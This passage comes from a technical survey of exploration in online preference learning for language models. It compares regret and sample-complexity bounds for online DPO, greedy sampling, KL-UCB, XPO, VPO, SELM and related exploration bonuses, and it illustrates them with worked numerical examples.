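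Their setting is close to that of Xiong and colleagues, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. A policy's parameters are its reward weights divided by β, and its error r is the distance from its parameters to those of the optimal policy. The theorem uses C(r), the worst feature coverage of any policy within distance r of the optimum. C is 1 at the optimum, where coverage is perfect, and larger values mean worse coverage. It can grow as fast as exp(2r). After a policy with error r is updated on n fresh comparisons, its squared error is at most proportional to C(r)/n. A smaller error improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the error further.

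In a simplified calculation, coverage takes its worst form, exp(2r), and all other constants are 1, so each update changes the error from r to exp(r)/√n. The error starts at r = 5, which corresponds to reward weights of size 0.5 with β = 0.1, and each batch contains 2,500 comparisons. The offline learner gets the same total number of comparisons, but all its responses come from the reference model.

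| Batches | Online error | Offline error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.48 |

An offline learner would need about 55 million comparisons to reach an error of 0.02. The online error then stops falling because each update uses only its own batch of 2,500 comparisons, which is too few for a more precise estimate.

However, the first batch must be large enough to guarantee progress, and the threshold in this calculation is 881 comparisons. With 625 comparisons per batch, the bound after the first update would be 5.9, which is worse than the starting error. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the starting distance to 10 and raises the threshold to 4.9 million comparisons.

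The full theorem has the same form. Once the batch size exceeds the threshold, the error shrinks at least geometrically until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. Write C for the coverage at the starting distance. To bring the error down to ε, online DPO needs a total number of comparisons of the order of the larger of

C · ln( 1/(βε) ) and 1/(β²ε²)

when rewards are at most about 1. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to pairs from the reference model can do better than about C/ε². This lower bound covers every offline method, including offline DPO. With C = 1 million, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and constants left out, the offline learner needs 100 million comparisons and the online one about 4.6 million. Online training still has to pay for coverage, but the cost of coverage no longer multiplies the cost of precision.

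If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the logarithm disappears as well. The learner can then start with one large batch, use smaller and smaller ones as coverage improves, and finish with another large batch for precision. Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, reach a related conclusion from experiments with five language models. They divide preference training into an early stage that benefits from diverse data and a later one that benefits from high-quality data.

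Noise in judges' choices doesn't cause the threshold. Kim and colleagues also analyse training on exact reward differences from a reward model instead of choices. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, but the batch still has to exceed a coverage threshold, because better feedback on the sampled responses can't make up for responses that the policy doesn't sample.

### Removing the threshold with designed comparisons

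Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that avoids the threshold. It adapts G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. For each prompt, the sampler finds the mix of responses that gives the best estimates of the rewards of all possible responses, then uses the same principle to choose how often to use each prompt. Half of each batch comes from this fixed design and half from the current policy. Two rounds of DPO, each with about d/(β²ε²) comparisons, are enough, whatever the reference model covers. Xiong and colleagues' scheme needs about d rounds and a new enhancer after each one.

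In the variant of the geometry example where symmetry earns reward, the best design draws half of its responses from the proofs that use no symmetry and makes the other half copies of the short proof. It leaves out the proofs that use only a little symmetry, because the widest contrast reveals the most about the value of symmetry. A pair from this design carries about 20 times as much information as a pair from the reference model.

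But the design assumes that the learner can list every possible response, including the short proof, knows each response's features, and can present it to a judge. It therefore searches by computation instead of by sampling. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the method can avoid solving a separate design problem for every prompt, and their experiments test ordinary on-policy training rather than this design.

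In one experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts. Over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly across five rounds. Offline DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data, levelled off after the first pass and sometimes got worse. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for general conversation with β = 0.05. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% before training to 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds, overtaking the offline version in the second, as one would expect if better responses make later batches more useful. However, average quality can rise steadily even if a model never finds its best responses, and the experiments didn't measure coverage or include a good response of known rarity.

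### How likely the worst case is

The two theorems agree on when learning can start. Constants aside, Kim and colleagues' fast convergence begins only when the batch is larger than C divided by the smallest feature variance under the optimum. This threshold is never less than one over the feature variance under the reference model. In Xie and colleagues' construction with β = 0.01, it is at least 268,000 comparisons, twice the 134,000 rounds for which online DPO can fail. For the original one-in-a-billion proof, it is at least a billion, about the number of draws needed to see the proof once. In the worst case, the threshold is also exponential in 1/β, because the distance from the reference model to the optimum grows in proportion to 1/β and coverage can worsen exponentially with distance.

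With a fixed reference model, as in the one-in-a-billion example, a given response takes equally long to find at every β. A smaller β only lets the optimal policy put substantial probability on rarer responses, which passive sampling may miss. In the construction of Xie and colleagues, the good response becomes harder to find as β falls because the reference model changes with β and makes that response rarer.

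Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. Within this range, the failure theorem doesn't apply at 0.1, allows six bad rounds at 0.05, and allows 134,000 at 0.01. These figures also depend on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio of reward to β matters.

The worst case assumes that ordinary responses reveal nothing about the best one, which is probably its least realistic part. In the symmetry example, a first batch of 20,000 pairs from the reference model gives a rough estimate of the short proof's reward. With β = 0.04, even if that estimate is slightly low, the next policy writes the short proof often enough for judges to compare it directly with others. A second batch of the same size reduces the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.04. This process uses no exploration bonus. The first batch would contain no clue about the reward of a proof that depends on an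 idea absent from all the ordinary ones.

Practical training runs depend heavily on clues of this kind because they draw few responses to each prompt. When Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model online, it wrote 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge compared two of them. A response with a 1% chance appears among 16 draws only 15% of the time, and the training set contained each prompt only once. The model also sampled each token from only its five most likely choices, which ruled out some responses. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their full method matched offline training on 200,000. That method includes deliberate exploration and other training changes, so the result doesn't measure what passive sampling can do alone. The performance of earlier online algorithms, which lacked these changes, collapsed after some number of batches. Adding a small positive constant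 to each training signal prevented the collapse.

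## Why some theorems say no extra exploration is needed

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can stay stuck at the reference model for exponentially many rounds. Over the same period, other theorists proved that the KL penalty makes online learning easier than an ordinary bandit problem, and some of their algorithms use no exploration bonus. Both sets of theorems are correct, and reconciling them requires looking at how the guarantees change with β and how error is defined. Most of these papers use the parameter η = 1/β, so a weak penalty means a large η.

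### Why the penalty makes errors cheaper

In an ordinary bandit, a small error in the estimated rewards can change the policy completely. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.005 higher. A learner that mistakenly estimates B to be 0.005 better will always give B, losing 0.005 per round. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the same learner gives B 51% of the time instead of the optimal 49%, and loses only 0.000125 on the regularised objective. If the true and estimated reward gaps both shrink tenfold, the loss shrinks tenfold without the penalty and a hundredfold with it.

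Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this into a bound on the number of samples. Write Δ(y) for the estimated reward of a response minus its true reward. If π is the regularised optimum for the estimated reward, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (1/β) · (average of Δ(y)²)

The average is over responses from a policy between π and π*, the optimal policy for some blend of the estimated and true rewards. Earlier analyses ignored the KL terms at this point and got the average of |Δ(y)| instead. After n samples, the squared error of an estimate typically shrinks like 1/n and the absolute error like 1/√n. Coming within ε of the best value therefore takes on the order of 1/(βε) samples instead of 1/ε².

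The same paper proves a lower bound that grows like the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². The two are equal at ε = β, so the penalty speeds up learning only when the target error is below β. With β = 0.01 and a target error of 0.1, for example, the penalty gives no speedup.

To reach this rate, Zhao and colleagues sample in two stages. The learner first draws about D²/β² responses from the reference model, where D² measures coverage. This is enough to estimate every response's reward to within β. The learner then computes the optimal regularised policy for that estimate, draws about 1/(βε) responses from that policy, and refits the reward on all the data. After the first stage, no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under the policies relevant to the analysis as under the policy collecting the data. The number of samples needed for coverage is therefore added to the number needed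 for precision, as in Kim and colleagues' later result for online DPO, and the learner needs no exploration bonus.

However, the method depends on good coverage. D² is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on any single response, divided by their average squared disagreement on the reference model's responses. With d features and a well-chosen reference model, D² can be as small as about d. But if two reward functions disagree only about the one-in-a-billion geometry proof, D² is one billion. At β = 0.04, the first stage would then need on the order of 600 billion responses.

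### Logarithmic regret through optimism

A few months later, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed the coverage assumption. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, is named after the upper confidence bound, the highest reward that is plausible given the data. In each round, it fits a reward function to the numerical ratings so far and adds a bonus that is larger for responses with more uncertain rewards. The next policy maximises this optimistic reward minus the KL penalty.

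With N candidate reward functions and an eluder dimension of d, the regularised regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

(1/β) · d · log(N·T)

Regret in an ordinary bandit can grow like √T, where T is the number of rounds. Increasing T from 1 million to 100 million multiplies √T by ten but raises log T by only a third.

The eluder dimension adds up how surprising each new response could be. A response's surprise is how far two reward functions can disagree on it while roughly agreeing on all the earlier responses. For K unrelated responses, the total is about K · log T, because each response can surprise the learner only a few times.

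The proof uses optimism because the bound on J(π*) − J(π) averages the squared error over a blended policy, and the learner has no data from that policy. If the estimate is optimistic, meaning the estimated reward is never below the true one, this average is largest under the learner's current policy. The learner collects responses from its current policy, so large errors there don't persist.

Zhao and colleagues connect the fast rate to practice, noting that RLHF has substantially improved 52-billion-parameter models with only tens of thousands of samples. This is consistent with their theorem, but a good starting model could explain it just as well.

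### Greedy sampling at the same rate

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a judge compares them. The learner fits a reward function to all comparisons so far and uses the regularised optimum for that estimate as its next policy. The regret is at most on the order of exp(1/β) · d · log(N·T), which has the same dependence on T as the bound for KL-UCB. A similar guarantee covers judges whose preferences don't follow from any reward function, such as judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

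The greedy gambler in the two-armed bandit can fail because he stops pulling one machine altogether. A regularised policy avoids this because, by the reach bound, every response keeps at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model, so random sampling eventually returns to it. In the paper's analysis, avoiding the bonus introduces a factor of exp(1/β), and the paper leaves open whether this factor is necessary.

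In the paper's simulations, with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods, but the regret curves were almost the same. At β = 1 the factor exp(1/β) is only 2.7, whereas at β = 0.1 it would be 22,000.

### How tight the bounds are

Ji and colleagues study the simplest case, with one prompt and K unrelated responses. They prove that KL-UCB's regret is at most of order (1/β) · K · log²T, and that no algorithm can guarantee less than about (1/β) · K · log T. The best previous upper bound grew with K². Once β falls below about √(K/T), the penalty is too weak to help, and the regret grows like √(KT), as it would without a penalty.

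With four responses and a million rounds, this switch comes at β = 0.002. Ji and colleagues simulated a problem of this size with a reference model that gave all four responses equally often. Without a penalty, the worst-case regret grew like √T. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, and slowed more for larger β.

These bounds can't be applied directly to a language model, which has so many possible responses that √(KT) would be far larger than T if they were all unrelated. The learner has to generalise between responses, so the bound again depends on the eluder dimension, which can be very large for a flexible class of reward functions.

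### A proof without the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove that greedy sampling has low regret whatever the eluder dimension. Their bound is of the order of

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T)

The proof for numerical rewards has three steps.

1. **Bound the regret by a squared error.** In round t, the regret is at most S_t/β. Here S_t is the average squared error of the current reward estimate over responses from a blended policy π′_t, as in the 2024 analysis.

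2. **Relate this error to past data.** The learner fitted its estimate to responses from the earlier policies π_1, …, π_(t−1). With high probability, the average squared errors under these policies add up to at most a number L, which grows only logarithmically with N and T. But S_t is an average under π′_t, which may favour other responses. The reach bound limits this mismatch. The blended policy gives no response more than exp(1/β) times its reference probability, and every earlier policy π_i gives it at least exp(−1/β) times that probability. Therefore

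   π′_t(y) / π_i(y) ≤ exp(2/β)

This makes S_t at most exp(2/β) times the error under any earlier policy. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier policies gives S_t ≤ exp(2/β) · L/(t − 1).

3. **Add up the rounds.** The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T, which gives the bound on total regret.

The second step doesn't use the fact that the policies improve. The same argument would work if all the data came from the reference model, and the factor would fall to exp(1/β). The theorem therefore shows that the reference model's responses eventually contain enough information, though the number needed may be exponential in 1/β. It doesn't show that sampling from an improving policy helps to discover anything.

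Wang and colleagues obtain the same order of regret for Bradley–Terry comparisons, and a regret bound with a factor of exp(3/β) for general preferences. Their bounds for optimistic algorithms with both kinds of feedback have no exponential factor but depend on the eluder dimension. The greedy guarantee for Bradley–Terry comparisons is better roughly when exp(2/β) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. Over a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above about 100 at β = 1 and about 6.7 billion at β = 0.1.

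A synthetic experiment illustrates the trade-off by comparing greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. The results are averages over ten runs of 5,000 rounds at each of ten penalty strengths, from β = 2 down to β = 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, greedy sampling sometimes settled on a worse response, and KL-UCB had lower regret.

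The experiment supports the trend but not the size of the bound. With the constants from the proof and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on regret is about 29,000 even at β = 2, which is higher than any regret possible in 5,000 rounds. The experiment also has only three possible responses, so it tests recovery from early mistakes more than the search for a rare response.

### Where the exponential cost goes

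Logarithmic regret describes how regret grows with T at a fixed β, whereas the failure theorem of Xie and colleagues describes how long a learner can be stuck as β falls. At β = 0.01, online DPO can fail for 134,000 rounds with regret of at least 1/8 in each, for a total of about 17,000. The regret bound of Wang and colleagues contains the factor (1/β) · exp(2/β), which is about 10⁸⁹ at this β, so a learner could be stuck throughout any conceivable training run without violating the bound.

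The failure construction also satisfies the assumptions of the greedy theorems. It needs only two candidate reward functions, the true one and a constant one that gives both responses the same reward. Until the good response appears, a greedy learner that breaks the tie in favour of the constant function stays at the reference model. So a guarantee for greedy sampling that covers every reference model and every tie-breaking rule must contain a factor exponential in 1/β. This partly answers the question that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* left open, although the construction requires a factor of only about exp(1/(8β)), far less than the bounds allow.

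The greedy guarantee also doesn't imply that training will find a rare response sooner than sampling from the reference model would. Suppose a response has a reward advantage of 1 and a reference probability of p. The regularised optimum produces it at least half the time only if exp(1/β) is at least about 1/p, which makes exp(2/β) at least about 1/p². For the one-in-a-billion proof, 1/p² is 10¹⁸, whereas drawing the proof from the reference model takes a billion attempts on average.

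KL-UCB's bound avoids the exponential factor, and in this example the algorithm also searches better. Suppose the learner knows that the short proof is possible but has never tried it. KL-UCB then assigns it the highest possible reward, 1. With β = 0.04, the policy would write the proof within a few hundred rounds, once it had learned that ordinary responses get little reward. Greedy sampling would have a 0.1% chance of finding it in a million rounds. But if there were a million equally rare candidates and only one were any good, KL-UCB would have to try about half of them on average, which the eluder dimension reflects.

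### What regularised regret measures

Even KL-UCB may never find the short proof if the penalty is strong. Its optimistic rewards are capped at 1, so the reach bound applies to its policy too. The table shows the effect on the one-in-a-billion proof over a million rounds. The last column gives the regularised regret of a learner that stays at the reference model throughout.

| β | KL-UCB's highest probability for the short proof | Highest chance of sampling it at least once | Regularised regret of staying at the reference model |
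|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 in a billion | 0.7% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 150 in a billion | 14% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 22 in a million | Nearly 100% | 2.2 |
| 0.04 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 170,000 |

In every row, a policy that always gave the short proof would earn almost a million more in plain reward. But at β = 0.2, the learner that never moves has a regularised regret of only 0.03 over the whole run. KL-UCB would probably not sample the proof either, and missing it would add little to its regret, because the regularised optimum also rarely gives the proof.

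Regularised regret correctly measures how well an algorithm optimises J, so this is not a flaw in the theorems. But the penalty makes the problem easier partly by lowering the standard of success. When β is large, a learner can meet that standard without discovering anything rare. At β = 0.04, the miss adds heavily to regularised regret, but the greedy bound is then far too large to rule it out.

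### When the reference model sometimes succeeds

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential factor with a condition that researchers can check. For tasks such as mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, it assumes that the reference model solves every problem with probability at least v_ref.

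Their method, A*-PO, first estimates the best achievable value for each prompt. This value is β · log Z, and Z is an average over the reference model's responses, so N sampled responses give an estimate V. The current policy then writes one response per prompt, and training minimises the squared difference between

β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) and r(x, y) − V(x)

At the regularised optimum, with an exact V, the two are equal for every response.

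Knowing V in advance pushes the policy away from the reference model, much as an exploration bonus would. Suppose the reward is 1 for the short geometry proof and 0 for everything else, with β = 0.04. The exact V is 0.17, so the loss on an ordinary response is zero only if its probability falls to 1/73 of its reference value. The policy therefore has to change, even if it has never written the short proof. But a learner that has to estimate V must first find the proof among the N reference responses. If all of them earn 0, the estimate is 0 too, and the loss is already zero at the reference model.

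The theorem compares the average reward of the learned policies with that of the regularised optimum, leaving out the penalty. One part of the error bound has the form

( M² · (complexity of the policy class) / N )^(1/4), where M is the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v_ref

At β = 0.04, exp(1/β) is 72 billion, but if the reference model solves each problem at least 5% of the time, M is only 20. The other parts shrink as the number of training rounds grows, and they depend on 1/β, but not exponentially. Brantley and colleagues conclude that training needs no deliberate exploration as long as v_ref is above zero.

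The size of v_ref still matters a lot. With v_ref = 0.05, reducing this part of the error to 0.1 takes about four million reference responses per prompt by the theorem's bound, before counting the complexity of the policy class. With v_ref = 10⁻⁹, the factor M² alone could reach 10¹⁸. In the experiments, A*-PO needed only eight reference responses per prompt to raise the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH500 benchmark from 62.8% to 76.2%, slightly above two standard reinforcement learning methods. But these runs used β = 0.5 to estimate V and β = 0.001 to train the policy, while the theorem assumes a single β.

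Brantley and colleagues also tried discarding every problem for which all eight answers sampled from the reference model were wrong. On a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut training time by 28% and slightly improved accuracy. They don't expect the trained model to solve problems that the reference model essentially never solves. A problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts would pass this filter less than 1% of the time.

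Whether the condition holds depends on what earns a reward. If any correct proof earns 1, the reference model almost always succeeds on the geometry prompt, since its laborious algebra is correct. The theorem then applies easily, but the reward doesn't favour the short proof over the algebra. If only the short proof earns 1, v_ref is one in a billion.

### Other penalties

The same trade-off between reach and ease of learning appears when a different divergence takes the place of KL. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study penalties of the form

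β · Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z · log z gives the usual penalty, also called reverse KL. They prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of the order of (1/β) · C · d · log(N·T), where the constant C depends on f. They also propose an algorithm that uses the derivative of f as a measure of uncertainty, which avoids computing a bonus in every round. Its distance from the optimum shrinks like 1/T.

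Their results cover reverse KL, forward KL (which swaps the two policies in the divergence), the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a sum of chi-squared and KL. They exclude total variation and plain chi-squared because the optimum under these divergences does not have the form the proofs need. Under plain chi-squared, for example, the optimal policy can assign zero probability to a response.

We can work out the constant C for the one-in-a-billion proof, again with a reward of 1 for the proof and 0 for everything else.

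| Penalty, with β = 0.1 | Probability of the short proof at the optimum | Constant C |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared plus KL | 5 in a billion | At most 1 |
| Reverse KL | 22 in a million | 1 |
| Forward KL | 90% | At least 900 million |
| Jensen–Shannon | 99.995% | At least 1 billion |

Adding a chi-squared penalty keeps the policy much closer to the reference model. The largest possible increase in a rare response's probability then grows roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially in 1/β. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that this penalty reduces reward overoptimisation, which is consistent with its tighter limit.

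Forward KL, by contrast, penalises a policy for giving up the reference model's usual responses, and the penalty hardly depends on how rare the new response is. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 would therefore write the short proof 90% of the time even if the reference model gave it once in a trillion attempts. The regret still grows only logarithmically with T, but C is at least as large as the largest ratio between the optimal policy and the reference model, so the guarantee becomes weaker in proportion to how rare such responses are.

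## Exploration bonuses and whether the penalty cancels them

KL-UCB can find a rare response because it adds a bonus wherever the reward is uncertain, but no formula gives this uncertainty for a neural network. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed almost the same substitute, an extra term in the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* later argued that the theory behind these bonuses fails because the KL penalty cancels them. Whether this happens depends on a constant that preferences cannot determine.

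### Optimism in one extra term

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), starts with an empty dataset and the reference model as its first policy, π_1. It then repeats four steps.

1. For a new prompt x_t, the current policy π_t writes a response y_t and the reference model writes another, ỹ_t.
2. A judge picks the better of the two.
3. The algorithm adds the labelled pair to its dataset.
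4. It takes as its next policy the one in the class Π that minimises

   α · Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i) + Σ (DPO loss on pair i)

   where both sums run over all rounds so far.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest J, which it can estimate on validation data. The number α sets the strength of the optimism. With α = 0, XPO is online DPO, except that the reference model writes the second response. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current policy instead can leave too little exploration when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

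To see why the extra term amounts to optimism, solve the formula for the regularised optimum for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + V, where V = β · log Z

V is the best achievable value of J under that reward. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives

V = (average reward of the reference model) − β · E_ref[ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Each policy is therefore optimal under some belief about V. Because the reference model's average reward is fixed, a policy with lower log-probabilities on reference responses implies a higher V. A policy that rarely gives those responses is optimal only if other responses earn much more reward.

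For example, in the construction where online DPO stays at the reference model, suppose that β = 0.01 and both responses in the first round are the ordinary one. The DPO loss is then the same for the two candidate policies, the reference model and the regularised optimum. But the log-probability of the ordinary response is almost 0 under the reference model and −37.5 under the optimum, so training selects the optimum for any positive α. In the second round, the new policy produces the good response and the judge compares it with an ordinary one.

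Optimism helps here because the good response is in fact better. If the two responses were equally good, each comparison would raise the optimistic policy's DPO loss by about 0.03 on average relative to the reference model's. The learner would then return to the reference model if α were below about 0.0008. With a larger α, the bonus would outweigh the evidence no matter how many comparisons the judge made.

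### What the guarantee depends on

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and R, and a policy class that contains the regularised optimum. It also assumes a limit V_max such that

| log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | ≤ V_max / β

for every policy in the class and every response. For policies that are optimal for some reward in the allowed range, V_max is about R. With α set to a value that shrinks like β/√T, the returned policy π̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

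J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R) · exp(2R) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|·T/δ) · log²T / T )

The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best value is roughly proportional to C_cov(Π) · log|Π| / ε², where C_cov(Π) is the coverability of the policy class Π and |Π| is the number of policies in it. There is no separate factor of exp(1/β).

The proof starts from an exact identity. Write e(y) for the error in a policy's implied reward, β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y). Then

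J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[ log π(y) − log π*(y) ] + E_π[ e(y) ] − E_ref[ e(y) ]

The first term is positive when the policy gives reference responses more probability than the optimum does. The policy is then not optimistic enough. The bonus keeps this term small. The other two terms measure how much more the policy overrates its own responses than it overrates the reference model's.

The DPO loss controls that error only on past pairs, so the proof has to relate the error on new responses to the error on past ones. Wang and colleagues' proof for greedy sampling used the reach bound to do this, which produced exp(2/β). Xie and colleagues use coverability instead. A new policy can have a large error that didn't show up in past data only if it puts more probability on responses that earlier policies rarely gave. Sampling from the new policy adds those responses to the data, so later policies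 can't have the same error on them. Over T rounds, the total error on new responses, measured relative to the error on past data, is at most of the order of C_cov(Π) · log T.

In the failure construction, coverability is at most 2 at every β, while online DPO needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β. But the construction's policy class contains only two policies, and one of them already gives the right answer. A class with separate policies for more candidate proofs has higher coverability, so XPO needs more comparisons. Xie and colleagues give only a crude general upper bound on coverability, the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, and the actual value for a class of real language models is unknown.

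The factor exp(2R) also remains. The number of comparisons scales with its square, exp(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, although a better choice of comparison partner can reduce it.

As with KL-UCB, optimism doesn't loosen the limit set by the objective, because V_max caps how much any policy in the class can raise a response's probability.

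### Minimising the loss

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best policy in the class in every round. Suppose each response has a list of features and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of them, up to normalisation. The DPO loss is then convex in the weights, so gradient descent can reach its minimum. But the objective also minimises the log-probability of a response, which is concave in the weights, and this can create many separate local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β falls, and note that the objective becomes convex again once β is about as large as the reward range.

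When training starts at the reference model, the bonus initially gives the policy no direction, apart from noise in the sampled batch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive the gradient of nearly the same bonus as an average over the current policy's responses, with each response weighted by π_ref(y)/π(y). When the policy equals the reference model, every weight is 1 and the average is exactly zero for any network.

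The bonus amplifies changes that DPO has already made to the policy. For unrelated responses, a gradient step on the bonus changes each response's score in proportion to π(y) − π_ref(y), so it raises responses that have gained probability and lowers those that have lost it. If a proof still has a probability of about one in a billion, the change in its score is also about one in a billion. In the two-policy construction, the learner compares the reference model with the optimum directly and jumps from one to the other, but gradient descent on a language model doesn't make that comparison.

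### Two sister methods

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, propose a method called VPO. They fit a reward function to the comparisons while adding a bonus for a high best achievable value V, and then rewrite the result as a loss on the policy. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a cautious method for offline data. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that the regularised regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

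exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ · d · T)

where C limits the size of the reward weights and κ compares the policy that supplies the bonus samples with the reference model. With C = 1, the exponential factor is 163,000 at β = 0.1 and more than 500 billion at β = 0.04. So the guarantee for VPO keeps the exponential cost that the XPO theorem avoids, even though their losses are nearly the same.

Cen and colleagues also simulated a bandit with ten responses and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the bonus for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. The simulation used β = 1, a value at which exponential factors hardly matter.

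The bonus in SELM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is the largest difference any policy could achieve between its own average reward and the reference model's, after subtracting the KL penalty. This leads to the same term as in XPO, the average log-probability of reference responses. Zhang and colleagues also prove a regret bound, using a technique they credit to Xie and colleagues. The bound as stated contains the factor exp(B), where B limits the log-ratio |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| itself, not β times it. For the one-in-a-billion proof at β = 0.04, B must be at least 20.7, so this factor multiplies the bound by at least about a billion.

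### The constant that preferences leave open

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* examines a bonus equal to the best achievable value, V = β · log Z. Following DPO, it replaces the reward with β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ). Then

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ π(y) = 1

and V = β · log 1 = 0 for every policy. The bonus disappears, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The paper concludes that training with the bonus and training without it lead to the same set of policies.

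The calculation is correct, but the substitution fixes a constant that the comparisons leave open. DPO's relation between reward and policy holds only up to a constant for each prompt. Leaving out that constant selects, for each policy, the one matching reward function whose best achievable value is zero. Restoring it creates a different problem, because the learner can then increase the bonus without limit and learn nothing. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises V by 5 but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

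Cen and colleagues point out this freedom themselves and remove it. They require the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy π_cal. Averaging the reward formula over these responses gives

0 = β · E_cal[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] + V

and therefore

V = −β · E_cal[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

This is the log-probability bonus. If the calibration policy is the reference model, V equals β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which is zero when π equals π_ref and positive otherwise. The geometry example shows the difference at β = 0.04.

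| Estimated rewards | V without centring | V after centring on reference responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every response | 0 | 0 |
| 5 for every response | 5 | 0 |
| 1 for the short proof, 0 for the rest | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 for the short proof, 5 for the rest | 5.17 | 0.17 |

Without centring, the second row ranks above the third, although that row gives no reason to try anything new. Centring makes the bonus favour the estimates in which the short proof is better.

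SELM centres the reward by subtracting the reference model's average reward. XPO doesn't need a separate centring step, because its regret identity compares the log-probabilities of two policies on the same reference responses, so any constant cancels.

The paper's appendix partly acknowledges this. It finds that SELM's original bonus vanishes and that the subtracted average leaves the log-probability term. It identifies no error in XPO's proof, arguing only that the method depends on the logarithm in the KL divergence. It objects that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses as calibration samples, and that their rewards do not average zero. A nonzero average would be harmless if the calibration policy were fixed, since subtracting a constant would make it zero. But rejected responses change with the policy and depend on the judge's choices, which violates the assumption of a fixed calibration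 policy.

The paper extends its objection to other divergences, where it finds that the bonus draws the policy towards the reference model. Under forward KL, for example, the bonus becomes the average of log u over reference responses, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y). This average is highest when the policy equals the reference model. Centring reverses the result here too. A policy that stays at the reference model pays no penalty and earns the reference model's average reward, which centring sets to zero. The best achievable value is therefore at least zero under any divergence, and it is zero only if staying put is optimal. Under forward KL, the centred bonus is

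V = β · E_ref[ log u + 1/u − 1 ]

which is positive for every policy except the reference model. The simple log-probability form is special to reverse KL, but the principle isn't.

So the penalty doesn't cancel a properly centred bonus, though it can make the bonus very small. At β = 0.1, the short proof raises V by only 0.000002, because even the optimal policy hardly ever gives it. Optimism under a KL penalty also favours untried responses with higher reference probability, because making them common incurs a smaller penalty. If the learner believed that the nonsense string, which has a reference probability of one in 10¹⁵, had a reward of 1, V at β = 0.04 would rise by 0.000003, compared with 0.17 for the short proof.

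### A more general bonus

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proposes a remedy called GEB. The bonus must give less encouragement to raise a response's probability as that response becomes more common under the policies that collected the data. The combined probability under all past policies is hard to compute, so the paper uses the reference model instead of those policies.

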